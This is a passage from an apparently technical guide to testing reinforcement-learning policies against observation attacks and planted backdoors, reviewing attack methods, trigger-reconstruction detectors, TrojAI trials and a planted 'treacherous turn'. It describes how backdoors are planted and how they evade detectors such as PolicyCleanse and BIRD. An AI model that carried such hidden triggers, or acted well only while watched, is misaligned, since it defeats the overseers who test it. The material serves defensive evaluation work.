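Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, tried six attacks on standard policies for four simulated robots. The attacks could change each number in the observation by at most 0.05 to 0.15, depending on the robot. The table gives the mean return under five of the attacks. "Largest action change" is the simpler attack that ignores later consequences.

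| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Largest action change | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,923 | 1,763 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 4,463 | 918 | 1,049 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 5,329 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

Random noise lowered Hopper's return by 5 per cent, while SA-RL lowered it by 97 per cent with alterations no larger than the noise. On Walker2d, even the attack that changed each action as much as possible lowered the return by only 3 per cent. An evaluator who stopped after that attack would have called the policy robust, although PA-AD could lower its return by 93 per cent. No attacker was the strongest on every robot, so running only one isn't enough.

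Li and colleagues also trained policies to withstand attack. In the worst case, their robust HalfCheetah policy lost 24 per cent of its return, a far smaller share than the standard policy lost. But its return without an attack was only 1,412, compared with 5,048 for the standard policy. Percentage losses can make a policy with a low return look robust, so an evaluator should also report the return under attack.

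### Tuning the attacker to the policy

A learned attacker has training settings of its own, such as how large a correction it makes after each batch of experience. Poor settings produce a weak attacker, and the best settings depend on the policy under attack. Andam and colleagues trained 432 PA-AD attackers with different combinations of settings against each of six defended policies, then listed the combinations that produced the strongest 5 per cent, about 22 for each policy. The lists had low Jaccard similarity, which is the number of combinations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For instance, two lists of 22 with four combinations in common have a similarity of 4/40 = 0.1.

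Andam and colleagues therefore repeat the search for every policy. They use 432 settings for PA-AD, 200 for SA-RL and 144 for Robust SARSA, with three random seeds each, making 2,328 attackers per policy. Earlier studies typically used between 30 and 200. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the minimum return and CVaR over all the attackers, because an adversary needs only one attack that works.

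One of their results also shows that a policy's measured worst-case return depends on the attack method used to test it. They used PA-ATLA to train a Walker2d policy against PA-AD attackers. The policy's return was 5,781 without an attack, 4,701 under the strongest SA-RL attacker, 3,736 under the strongest PA-AD attacker and 1,624 under Robust SARSA. A test using only PA-AD attackers would have put its worst-case return at more than twice its return under Robust SARSA.

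Attacking six policies this thoroughly took about 8,300 processor-hours per task. Each training method took roughly 1,400 of those hours, or a little under a day on a machine with 64 processor cores, which is practical for a policy that will control real equipment. Andam and colleagues also tried a smaller search, sampling between 7 and 56 Robust SARSA settings at random. No sample contained an attacker stronger than the best one from the full grid, but the larger samples came close.

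The published worst-case returns are probably a little too high for all six methods, because Andam and colleagues trained several versions of each defence, kept the one that did best against the full set of attackers, and then reported results against the same set. A supplier who retrains a policy after each failed test creates a similar problem, so the evaluator should keep some attackers back for the final test.

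### Attacks aimed at a chosen behaviour

SA-RL, PA-AD and Robust SARSA normally aim to lower the return, which is a poor match for an adversary with a particular behaviour in mind. Bai and colleagues designed RAT for such an adversary. It first needs a description of the behaviour, which it gets from comparisons. A judge looks at two short clips and picks the one closer to what the attacker wants. A reward model then learns to give the preferred clip the higher total reward R, using the formula

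P(judge prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

RAT then uses this reward to train an "intention policy", which behaves as the adversary wants, with ordinary reinforcement learning. Finally, it trains an attacker to alter the victim's observations to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the victim and the intention policy, with more weight on the states that matter most for success.

Bai and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms, each trained for one of eight jobs, such as opening a window. In one set of trials, the attacker tried to make the arm bring an object to within 5 cm of a place the attacker had chosen. In a second set, the attacker tried to make the arm do the opposite of its job, such as closing the window. The table gives the average success rate over the eight jobs.

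| Attack | Object to the attacker's chosen place | Opposite of the job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 0% | 1% |
| PA-AD with the learned reward | 1% | 26% |
| SA-RL with the learned reward | 13% | 14% |
| SA-RL with an exact reward for the behaviour | 63% | 24% |
| RAT | 85% | 91% |

PA-AD was one of the strongest attackers when the aim was to ruin a walking robot's return, but it almost never made robot arms put an object where the attacker wanted it, even when given the exact reward. An evaluator who tested these arms only with PA-AD would have wrongly concluded that nobody could steer them. Results also varied by task. When the victim's task was to close a window, SA-RL with the exact reward moved the object to the chosen place 99 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for RAT.

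Most of RAT's strength comes from the intention policy. Without it, RAT's success rate fell from 99 to 22 per cent on one drawer task and from 84 per cent to zero on one tap task. Collecting comparisons from people could be a practical obstacle. In the tests, a script that always gave the right answer made up to 9,000 comparisons per task. A person taking five seconds over each would need more than 12 hours to make 9,000.

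To measure how controllable a policy is, an evaluator can train a separate RAT attacker for each thing the policy must never do. A high success rate isn't evidence of a backdoor, since RAT attackers also succeeded against robot arms whose training nobody had tampered with.

### Agents with world models

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and use its predictions to plan or to practise. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four such agents from the Dreamer family on 20 simulated tasks. These agents condense each camera image into an internal state that also includes information from earlier images. An actor network uses this state to choose actions, and a critic network uses it to estimate future reward.

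The attacker had full access to the agent and could alter each pixel slightly. Zhang and colleagues gave it five goals and recorded which goal did the most damage for each of the 80 combinations of agent and task.

| Attacker's goal | Most damaging in |
| --- | --- |
| Lower the critic's estimate of future reward | 32 of 80 |
| Make the choice of action more random | 28 of 80 |
| Move the action probabilities away from normal | 12 of 80 |
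| Shift the internal state | 4 of 80 |
| Make the internal state conflict with the world model's prediction | 4 of 80 |

The most obvious goal, changing the agent's actions, produced the strongest attack in only 12 cases. Attacks on the critic succeeded even though the critic doesn't choose the actions. The actor and the critic share an internal state, so an image that lowers the critic's estimate of future reward probably also gives the actor false information about its surroundings.

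Timing also matters for an agent with a memory. Zhang and colleagues averaged each agent's score over several perturbation sizes, on a scale where 1 is full marks. On four of the tasks, R2-Dreamer scored 0.912 under random noise in every frame. When the attacker targeted the critic, the score was 0.442 with every frame altered, 0.678 with the first half of the episode altered, 0.737 with the second half altered and 0.890 with only every fourth frame altered. Zhang and colleagues take the difference between the halves as a sign that early alterations corrupt the agent's memory and keep doing harm after they stop. The effect looks modest, because if the unattacked score is around 0.95, half the damage of a full attack would leave a score of about 0.70, which lies between the results for the two halves.

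Filtering the agents' input images with JPEG compression or median filtering recovered some of the lost score when the attacker didn't know about the filter, but less when the attacker took it into account. An evaluator should therefore keep the policy's filters in place both when training the attacker and when testing the policy against it.

*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice among these many kinds of attack, which is slow to make by hand. A language model proposes attack settings, starting from ones that worked on similar tasks. Short trials screen the proposals, and longer trials confirm the best. Against DreamerV3, an agent from the same family, the settings found this way caused an average normalised fall in reward of 1.034 on 26 Atari games and 0.682 on 20 control tasks. Settings chosen at random caused falls of 0.446 and 0.352, so a tester using them would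 have found about half as much damage.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from a better search method. The search could set the perturbation size, so it may have done better partly by using larger perturbations. It also took about 45 per cent longer than random selection on Atari and twice as long on the control tasks. When Guo and colleagues removed both main parts of their method in a separate Atari experiment, the fall in reward only shrank from 0.665 to 0.615. Still, the comparison gives good reason to distrust a robustness claim based on a few untuned attacks.

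### Setting up the test

The evaluator first has to decide how much access to give the attacker. It makes sense to start with white-box access, even if no real adversary is likely to have it, because a policy that withstands a well-tuned white-box attack is less likely to fail against weaker adversaries. If the policy fails, a second test with realistic access shows whether the weakness matters in practice. For a delivery robot, that might mean an attacker that can only move other people and objects around. Keeping the weights secret offers limited protection. On one arm-reaching task, Zhang and colleagues designed image alterations for one Dreamer agent and tested them on the other three. Those three averaged only 23 to 45 per cent of the maximum score, depending on which agent the alterations were designed for.

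The perturbation limit should come from the threat model. A figure such as 0.15 has to be translated into degrees, centimetres or pixel brightness before anyone can judge whether an adversary could cause a change that large and whether anyone would notice it. Testing several limits is better than testing one, because a single test can miss a steep decline just beyond its limit. The Walker2d policy that Andam and colleagues trained with their own method had a return of 3,190 under Robust SARSA at a limit of 0.05, but 1,936 at 0.075 and 910 at 0.1. The limit also determines which planted triggers an attacker could find. If a trigger adds 5 to every number in the observation, an attacker limited to changes of 1 will never produce it, however long it trains.

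The attacker's budget includes how long each attacker trains and how many settings the evaluator tries. In the tests by Andam and colleagues, SA-RL and PA-AD attackers trained for 2 million steps, as long as the policies did. There is no standard budget, but the evaluator can plot the lowest return found so far against the number of attackers tried. If the line is still falling when the budget runs out, the evaluator should report that.

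Attackers also need to be trained with several random seeds, because a training run can fail by chance. If only one run in five produces a strong attacker, three runs would fail to produce one 51 per cent of the time, and ten runs 11 per cent. Trying many attackers can also make the policy look weaker than it is, because the lowest of many noisy scores is partly luck. If 2,328 attackers all left a policy with a true return of 1,000, and each measured score had a standard error of 30, the lowest score would be around 895. Running the strongest few attackers again on fresh episodes removes this bias.

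Some results suggest that the attacker was too weak. An attacker that can leave observations alone should never increase the return it is trying to reduce, yet Li and colleagues' robust Hopper policy scored 3,156 under an attack based on the critic's estimates and 2,101 without an attack. An attacker with a larger limit can do everything that one with a smaller limit can, so a return that rises clearly with the limit means the search has failed. It is also suspicious if a trained attacker does no more damage than random noise, or if the best settings lie at the edge of the range tried.

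Software faults can also make a policy look robust. Andam and colleagues found one in the widely copied code for SA-Reg, a defence that searches for the worst alteration of each observation during training. The search starts from the unaltered observation, where the gradient is zero, so it needs random noise to move away from that point. The code made the noise far too small, and early in training the search hardly moved. An attack with the same fault would do almost no damage to any policy. To catch this kind of error, the evaluator can run the same attackers on an undefended policy for the same task. If they can't bring an undefended Hopper policy well below its usual score of about 3,000, a good score for the policy under test is not evidence that it is robust.

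## Reconstructing a planted trigger

Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, is a search for an input or a sequence of moves that activates a backdoor planted in a policy. The evaluator has the policy and an environment to run it in, but no example of the trigger. The search targets the backdoor specifically, whereas a learned attacker may damage the policy without finding it.

The trigger could take many forms. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes instant triggers, which fit into a single observation, from sequential ones, which extend over several steps. Instant triggers include a patch of pixels and many of the triggers in *UNIDOOR* (2025), which set one number in the observation to a fixed value. In CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a cart, a cart position of -4.8 makes the policy push the cart to the right. Sequential triggers include the opponent's movements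 in *BACKDOORL*.

Nobody could find a sequential trigger by trying every possibility. In the two-robot contests, a four-legged robot sets 8 motor commands at each step and a humanoid sets 17, so a 25-step trigger consists of 200 numbers for the first and 425 for the second. Even if each number had only two possible values, the four-legged robot would have about 10^60 possible sequences. But a policy trained to respond to one trigger usually responds to similar ones too, so the evaluator only needs to find a sequence close to the planted one.

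### Neural Cleanse

Many reconstruction methods build on *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a method for image classifiers. A backdoored classifier gives almost any image the attacker's chosen label when the trigger is present. A small patch is therefore enough to change almost any image's label to that one, whereas changing it to any other label takes a much larger alteration.

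Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that works for each label. It combines an image x with a pattern of colours Δ, using a mask m that has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 0 the original pixel remains, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. For each label y, the method adjusts m and Δ to minimise

classification error for y on x′ + λ · |m|

where |m| is the sum of the mask values, so the second term penalises large patches. The weight λ changes during the search so that the patch still works on more than 99 per cent of the test images. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the others, it is probably the attacker's target.

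Wang, Yao and colleagues tested this method on six backdoored classifiers and their clean versions, and it distinguished them every time. Each reconstructed patch worked on more than 97.5 per cent of images, although some looked nothing like the original trigger. In one face recogniser, the original trigger had a size of 3,481, while the reconstructed one had a size of only 311 and was in a different part of the image.

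### The outlier rule

To decide whether a patch is unusually small, Neural Cleanse uses a rule based on the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Later methods apply the same rule to returns. Suppose an evaluator runs a policy nine times against a harmless opponent and gets returns of 12, 41, 44, 46, 47, 48, 50, 51 and 53, where the 12 was an ordinary accident. The median is 47. The distances from it are 35, 6, 3, 1, 0, 1, 3, 4 and 6, and the median of these distances is 3, which is the MAD. The anomaly index of a new result x is

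index = |x − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

If the results follow a bell curve, the constant 1.4826 puts the index roughly in units of standard deviations. A candidate trigger that lowers the return to 20 has an index of 27/4.45 = 6.1, and one that lowers it to 33 has an index of 3.1. With a threshold of 4, only the first counts as an outlier.

The ordinary mean and standard deviation would have missed both. The accident pulls the mean down to 43.6 and raises the standard deviation to 12.4, so a return of 20 is only 1.9 standard deviations below the mean. A few extreme values hardly change the MAD. But the accident has an index of 7.9, so a single low return is weak evidence, and the evaluator should replay any promising candidate on fresh episodes. The rule also fails when more than half of the reference returns are identical, because the MAD is then 0 and any lower return counts as an outlier.

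The threshold matters because a search makes many comparisons. On a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of ordinary values lie more than 2 standard deviations below the median. Neural Cleanse uses a threshold of 2, which would wrongly flag about 29 labels in a face recogniser trained on 1,283 people. It wrongly flagged 23 in the backdoored version of such a model but none in the clean version, so chance can't be the whole explanation. A threshold of 4 would flag only about 1 ordinary value in 32,000, but a search that tries hundreds of thousands of candidates could still produce several false hits.

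### Why the image method transfers poorly

Neural Cleanse needs a list of labels to test one at a time. The few actions in an Atari game can serve as labels, but a robot's motor commands are continuous and can't be listed this way. Some backdoors also have no single target action because they make the policy act at random.

Patch size is also a weaker clue for policies than for classifiers, because a small change to the screen can correctly change a clean policy's action. A stop sign with a small sticker is still a stop sign, but in Breakout the best move may change if the ball is a few pixels further left.

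The damage also takes time to appear. *PolicyGuard* (2026) finds that backdoored agents typically need at least 7 consecutive malicious steps to fail in Atari games and 10 in simulated robot contests. An evaluator who scores a candidate trigger only by the policy's next action will miss this delayed damage. If the trigger is an opponent's behaviour, the evaluator also can't insert it directly into the observation. They have to make the opponent perform the behaviour and use the simulator to generate the policy's observations.

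*Plan2Cleanse* tests Neural Cleanse as a repair method on backdoored Atari policies. A Breakout policy scored 16.25 with triggers present and 22.93 without them. The repair lowered these scores to 6.45 and 8.22, which are both larger drops than the trigger had caused.

### PolicyCleanse trains an opponent

The first method designed for sequential triggers is *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022). It freezes the agent under test and trains an opponent against it, much as the learned attackers are trained. The main difference is that this opponent has only a short time to act.

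Each attempt has two phases. In the performing phase, the opponent moves for 10 steps against a humanoid or 40 steps against a four-legged robot, and earns the negative of the tested agent's reward. In the observing phase, the opponent stands still for 50 steps while the evaluator adds up the agent's rewards. The opponent gains 1,000 if the agent collapses during this phase and loses 1,000 otherwise. Over many attempts, it learns which opening moves are followed by a collapse.

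The four-legged robot counts as collapsed when its total reward is low enough to have an anomaly index of at least 4 relative to 500 runs against a motionless opponent. A humanoid counts as collapsed when it falls over. The waiting period makes backdoored agents easier to distinguish from clean ones, and detection improved as Guo and colleagues lengthened it, up to 50 steps.

The trial covered Run to Goal with four-legged robots, and Run to Goal, You Shall Not Pass and Sumo with humanoids. Each setting had 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents. The search ran from many random seeds, and one success was enough to label an agent as backdoored. This method classified every agent correctly.

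Individual searches were much less reliable. The lowest success rates within 2,000 training rounds were 11.6 per cent of seeds for four-legged robots and 36.6 per cent for humanoids. These low rates probably come from agents trained to stand still or act at random when triggered, which fail less often than agents trained to lose quickly. At 11.6 per cent, an evaluator needs 25 seeds for a 95 per cent chance of finding the trigger. A full search takes about six hours on one older graphics card, so 25 searches in a row would take about six days. In a separate test, three seeds were enough to catch every backdoor.

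There were no false alarms among 50 clean agents, but by the rule of three, the false alarm rate in that setting could still be as high as 6 per cent. All the backdoored agents had networks with memory, but the clean agents in three of the four settings did not. An agent without memory can't stay triggered after the opponent has gone still, so the trial doesn't show how often clean agents with memory would cause false alarms in those settings.

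Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary that beat clean runners in You Shall Not Pass, yet PolicyCleanse found no triggers in the clean agents there. This is probably because PolicyCleanse uses a short performing phase, while Gleave and colleagues' adversary could act for the whole game. A policy that keeps failing long after a brief cue is better evidence of a planted backdoor than one that fails while an adversary is attacking it.

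### BIRD uses the agent's own expectations

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) starts from a trace that many attacks leave in the value network, or critic, which estimates future reward. An attacker who poisons rewards gives the agent extra reward for obeying the trigger, and the critic learns to predict this along with the real reward. If the critic normally predicts 10 points and the attacker adds 5 for obedience, the trained critic predicts about 15 when the trigger appears. The extra reward is absent once the agent is in use, so the true return falls just when the critic predicts a higher one.

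BIRD searches for a change Δ to the observation that raises the critic's value estimate. A clean agent's critic has never been trained on rewards tied to a trigger, so a change that raises its estimate should either help the agent or make little difference, unless the change only exploits an error in the critic. To reduce that risk, the search uses the critic's estimates but not its gradients. It also penalises large or scattered changes, on the assumption that a trigger is a small, solid patch.

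The evaluator then runs the agent with the reconstructed change present at every step and calculates

φ = (mean return with Δ − mean return without it) / largest possible difference in return

BIRD labels the agent as backdoored if φ is -0.9 or lower. In a task where returns run from 0 to 100, a fall from 95 to 3 gives φ = -0.92 and meets this threshold, while a fall from 95 to 40 gives -0.55 and doesn't.

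Chen and colleagues tested five backdoored and five clean policies in each of nine settings and reported F1 scores. If a detector makes TP correct alarms, FP false alarms and FN misses,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In three settings, they also replaced the fall in return with the size of the reconstructed patch, the measure Neural Cleanse uses, and chose the best threshold for that size.

| Setting | F1 using the fall in return | F1 using patch size |
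| --- | --- | --- |
| Q\*bert | 0.909 | 0.571 |
| StarCraft team combat (COMA) | 1.000 | 0.347 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.667 | 0.263 |

With five policies of each kind, an F1 of 0.909 means that BIRD caught all the backdoors and raised one false alarm. In You Shall Not Pass, BIRD did no better than a detector that labels every policy backdoored, which would score 10/15 = 0.667. No result on ten policies gives an F1 of exactly 0.347 or 0.263, so those two figures may be averages. Neural Cleanse did poorly wherever it could run, but the Atari backdoors in the main comparison put it at a disadvantage because they had no single target action for it to find.

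The strict threshold may be part of the trouble in You Shall Not Pass. The real trigger cut the backdoored agents' win rate from 52.8 to 16.5 per cent. This 69 per cent fall is serious but short of BIRD's 90 per cent threshold. The reconstructed trigger may do more damage than the real one because it stays on throughout the game, while the opponent uses the real one only at the start.

BIRD also needs the critic, which a supplier can leave out because the policy works without it. A dishonest supplier could also attach a clean critic, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

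### Plan2Cleanse searches a tree of moves

*Plan2Cleanse* uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method used in game-playing programs, to explore possible sequences of the adversary's moves. It doesn't train an opponent or need access to the policy's network.

The search starts from one state of the simulator, and each branch adds one move. To choose a new move, it either picks at random or picks from the region around the most damaging move found so far at that point. That region contains every move closer to this one than to any other move already tried, so it shrinks as the search tries more moves nearby. The simulator then plays on for a fixed number of steps, with the tested policy responding as usual, and the search updates its estimate of the damage:

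Q(s, a) = loss at this step + γ · max over next moves a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here γ reduces the weight of later losses. Taking the maximum matters because a trigger may be one harmful sequence among many harmless ones. If the policy loses 50 points in one of 100 continuations and none in the rest, the average loss is only 0.5, but the maximum is 50. Later attempts then concentrate on the opening moves of that sequence. At the end, the evaluator replays the best candidates to check that they still work.

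The trial used ten backdoored policies in each environment. Besides the two Run to Goal contests, it included a simulated mobile phone network, where the policy assigns phones to base stations and the adversary is one of the phones. Some network policies responded readily to their triggers and others only rarely. Each method ran from 500 seeds, with up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The table shows the share of seeds from which each method found a valid trigger.

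| Backdoored policy | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-legged robot | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Phone network, responds readily | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, responds moderately | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, rarely responds | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Against the four-legged robot, a baseline of random moves did about as well as PolicyCleanse, so training an opponent gave no advantage at this budget. Against the humanoid, random moves almost never worked, and both methods did clearly better.

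Repeating a search helps less than the average success rate implies. If each search of a rarely responding network policy had an independent 73.5 per cent chance of finding the trigger, three searches would find it 98 per cent of the time. But the results varied, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points. If some policies are harder to search than others, extra seeds will mostly find the same triggers again in the easy ones.

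The paper also reports an average of 46 simulator steps per trigger found in the humanoid, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. This is hard to reconcile with the table. Forty-six steps allow fewer than five ten-move sequences, which gives a guided search little data, and a random search would need tens of thousands of attempts. The success rates at 1,000 episodes are a safer basis for planning a test.

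Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean policies, but this was a sanity check, whereas Guo and colleagues ran a trial on 50 clean agents. In another test, it raised no false alarms in 100,000 episodes with random noise added to the rewards. By the rule of three, the chance of a false alarm in a search of 1,000 episodes could still be as high as 3 per cent.

The reconstructed sequences resembled the real triggers only loosely. For the humanoid, their average distance from the true trigger was 68 per cent of the distance between the true trigger and ordinary movement, and for the four-legged robot it was 79 per cent. The reconstructions are good enough to show that a backdoor exists, but blocking only those exact moves would leave many others that activate it.

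For image patches in Atari games, Plan2Cleanse solves an easier problem, which is to locate a patch that the evaluator has already recorded without recognising it. It divides the screen into 49 squares, covers each in turn, and notes which ones change the policy's action when covered. If exactly one square changes the action, the frame counts as a vote for that square. The method can reveal a trigger only if some of the frames already contain it, and in the test about one in ten did. Even then, the margin between backdoored and clean policies was sometimes narrow. The correct square got 14 of 15 votes for one backdoored policy, while 9 of the 18 votes for a clean policy shown the same kind of frames went to one square.

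### Control that leaves the return alone

All three methods assume that a trigger causes a low return, an inflated value estimate or a visible failure. Some definitions of a backdoor include this assumption. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) describes an adversary who aims to reduce the return. Wang and colleagues likewise trained the victims in *BACKDOORL* to lose quickly, and PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse did best on these backdoors.

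An attacker who knows about PolicyCleanse can make the triggered policy fail more slowly, so that nothing unusual appears within 50 steps. When Guo and colleagues tried this, the altered backdoors escaped detection in all four games. But the attack became at least 19.6 per cent less effective, and in three games the triggered agents failed barely more often than clean ones. Hiding from this search therefore makes a backdoor much less useful to an attacker who wants outright failure.

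An attacker with another aim may not lower the agent's return. In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019), the agent trains on the user's reward until the trigger appears and on the adversary's reward afterwards. The adversary's reward could be for anything, including competent work towards a different goal. Each trigger in *UNIDOOR* produces a specified action, such as firing one engine of a lunar lander, and whether this lowers the return depends on when it happens.

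The LavaWorld agent that turns a full circle before crossing is hard to detect from its returns. The circle lowers the return by only 0.012, while ordinary returns have a standard deviation of 0.05. In a single episode, a candidate trigger must lower the return by 0.2 to reach an anomaly index of 4. Averaging over about 280 episodes would bring the circle's index to 4, but a budget of 1,000 episodes would then cover only three candidates. Running each layout with and without the trigger would reveal the four extra steps much sooner. A clean agent may also take a few extra steps when something unfamiliar appears, so the evaluator would still have to look at what the agent did.

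PNAct is harder for searches that look for low returns, because its triggers keep the return normal or raise it. If the return rises, such a search would rank the true trigger below using no trigger and move away from it.

An attacker can avoid producing an inflated value estimate just as easily. The malicious simulator built by Rathbun and colleagues never changes the rewards. During training, it lets an agent that obeys the trigger continue normally and creates difficulties for one that ignores it. The critic therefore learns no bonus that BIRD could detect. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) also left the rewards unchanged. They planted backdoors by editing the weights of trained policies and report that these backdoors evaded BIRD.

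The simulator attack also complicates reconstruction, which needs a trustworthy environment. An evaluator who searches in the supplier's simulator may be using the tool that planted the backdoor. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect, but they warn that inspection can miss things.

The searches also cover only the kinds of trigger their designers expected. A search over ten moves by an opponent won't find a trigger that takes 100 moves, or one that is a pattern of colours on a wall. Reese and colleagues note the same limit in the image and language trials of TrojAI, where reconstruction assumed a small and consistent trigger.

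### Searching for harm or for a named behaviour

*Plan2Cleanse* lets the evaluator replace the return in the search procedure with any score for an unwanted outcome. Its trial already did this in part. The humanoid counted as triggered when it fell over, and the phone network counted as triggered when another phone with a steady signal lost its connection.

An evaluator looking for unsafe behaviour can score each candidate sequence by its expected safety cost. The made-up PNAct trigger would stand out because it raised a robot's mean cost from 22 to 60, an anomaly index of about 7.6 if ordinary costs have a standard deviation of 5. An evaluator looking for a specific action can use the attack success rate as the score instead.

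Rare events need a different acceptance rule, because if most runs have a cost of 0, the MAD is 0 too. Counting how often the event occurs works better. Suppose none of 500 random sequences makes a robot enter a forbidden area, but one candidate does so in all ten replays. By the rule of three, the rate for random sequences is below 0.6 per cent, so luck can't plausibly explain ten in a row.

Scoring only whether an event happened also gives a search little guidance. Every sequence that stops short of the forbidden area scores 0, even one that brings the robot right up to the edge. Scoring the distance from the area, or from the target action, shows whether the search is getting closer. The cruder score is sometimes enough, however. Plan2Cleanse still found triggers from nearly every seed in both Run to Goal contests when it received only a final +1 for a win and -1 for a loss.

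The main drawback is that the evaluator needs a separate search for each outcome. At about six hours per PolicyCleanse run, searching for ten forbidden behaviours with five seeds each would take about 300 hours on one graphics card. More searches also produce more false alarms. Some hits will also be weaknesses that nobody planted, like those of Bai and colleagues' robot arms, so the evaluator should run the same search on a clean policy if there is one. Making the attacker stop early, as PolicyCleanse does, also helps because it shows whether the behaviour continues.

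None of this finds a behaviour that the evaluator didn't think to list. The evaluator can instead look for any candidate trigger that sharply changes what the policy does, whether or not the change seems harmful. The Atari screening in *Plan2Cleanse* works this way, recording any change of action regardless of its effect on the score. This is much harder when the candidates are an opponent's moves, because a good policy should change its behaviour when its opponent does something new.

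## Telling backdoored policies from clean ones: the TrojAI trials

An evaluator can also check a policy without searching for its trigger, by comparing it with policies known to be clean or backdoored. A classifier learns which measurable properties separate the two groups and estimates which group a new policy belongs to. TrojAI tested this approach on LavaWorld and three later reinforcement-learning tasks.

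### How the trials worked

The TrojAI programme started in 2020 and grew in 2022 to cover more kinds of AI. IARPA describes the programme's goal as software that can check a finished system before deployment. Research teams wrote the detectors, while evaluators at NIST and several other laboratories built the models to test them on. According to Reese and colleagues, the evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors.

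Each round of the competition covered one task and split its models into three sets. NIST published the training set with labels so that teams could develop their detectors. It kept the test and holdout sets on its own machines. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, which NIST ran without an internet connection. The team got back scores and logs but never saw the hidden models, so it could not inspect them by hand. This roughly matches the position of a buyer who receives a finished model and wants an automatic check.

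For each model, a detector returns a probability p that the model has a backdoor. NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, the average over all models of

loss = −ln p for a backdoored model, −ln(1 − p) for a clean one

A detector that always outputs 0.5 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half that. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. Giving a clean model a 0.9 probability of being backdoored produces a loss of 2.3 for that model, and giving it 0.999 produces a loss of 6.9. Teams therefore put a lot of work into making their probabilities more cautious, which did not help them tell backdoored models from clean ones.

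TrojAI later switched to ROC-AUC as its main score. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ROC-AUC and cross-entropy can rank detectors differently. In Randomized LavaWorld, six detectors from the Perspecta team had an average ROC-AUC of 0.999 but a cross-entropy of 0.448. Four detectors from another team had a slightly lower ROC-AUC, 0.979, but a much better cross-entropy, 0.261. Even when a detector has a good ROC-AUC, the buyer still has to choose the score at which it raises an alarm.

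### The later environments

The three tasks after LavaWorld all use in-distribution triggers. In Randomized LavaWorld, once the agent had seen the plus sign of lava during training, it was rewarded for the rest of the episode only for stepping into one of the sign's five squares. The evaluators generated layouts in which the agent was certain to see the plus sign, because it would otherwise have seen the sign too rarely to learn the behaviour in a reasonable time.

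Colorful Memory, the task with the patterned walls, requires a network with memory. The agent can't see the object in the first room and the two objects at the end of the corridor together, and the trigger pattern is also out of sight by the time it heads for one of the two objects. A backdoored agent therefore has to remember both the object and whether it saw the pattern. If it saw the pattern, it goes to the wrong object. The evaluators thought memory might make detection harder, although they accept that this task requires little of it.

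The driving task is a modified version of Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot environments. A wheeled robot has to reach a green target without hitting a red obstacle, and blocks around it act as bystanders. The robot's simulated lidar reports the direction and distance of the target, the obstacle and any bystanders on separate channels. When the bystanders flank or tail a backdoored robot, it heads for the obstacle instead of the target.

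The evaluators also tried to produce what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an agent behaves well until its observers can no longer stop it. They built simple environments in which a signal or a second agent represented the observer, and set the rewards to favour such a turn. Ordinary training never produced a treacherous turn, but they could easily plant the same behaviour by tampering with the training data.

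### Weight analysis

Planting a backdoor changes a network's weights, and weight analysis looks for traces of that change without running the policy. A version by the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) first summarises each layer of every labelled policy. The summary includes the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread of the weights, and the layer's singular values, which measure how strongly it amplifies different combinations of inputs. The method then uses the summaries and labels to train a classifier, such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. To test a new policy, the detector calculates the same summary and passes it to the classifier.

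Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, moves many of a policy's weights without changing its behavior. Two policies trained from different random starting points can differ in the same way, so comparing their weights one by one may match weights that serve unrelated functions. Summaries such as the average, the maximum and the singular values avoid this problem because a swap doesn't change them.

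Another method uses individual weights anyway. It measures how well each weight separates the clean training policies from the backdoored ones, keeps the best 1,000, and combines them using logistic regression. With so many weights and only a few hundred policies, some will separate the groups by luck. Sorting each block's weights by size removes the ordering problem. On small networks that classify handwritten digits, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. In the lava tasks, the unsorted version did as well or slightly better.

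A detector from the research company SRI does run the policy. It records ordinary observations and calculates how a small change in each would affect the policy's choice of action:

J = ∂z / ∂o

Here z is the network's score for an action, o is one number in the observation, and J is large when o strongly affects z. The detector also computes this sensitivity for the network's estimate of future reward, then gives all the results to a classifier trained on labelled policies. In an example from Reese and colleagues, lava ahead counts against moving forward for a clean agent but not for a backdoored one, even though no trigger is present.

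The table gives the ROC-AUC of the three methods on the two lava tasks.

| What the detector examines | LavaWorld | Randomized LavaWorld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries of the weights | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Selected individual weights | 1.00 | 0.89 |
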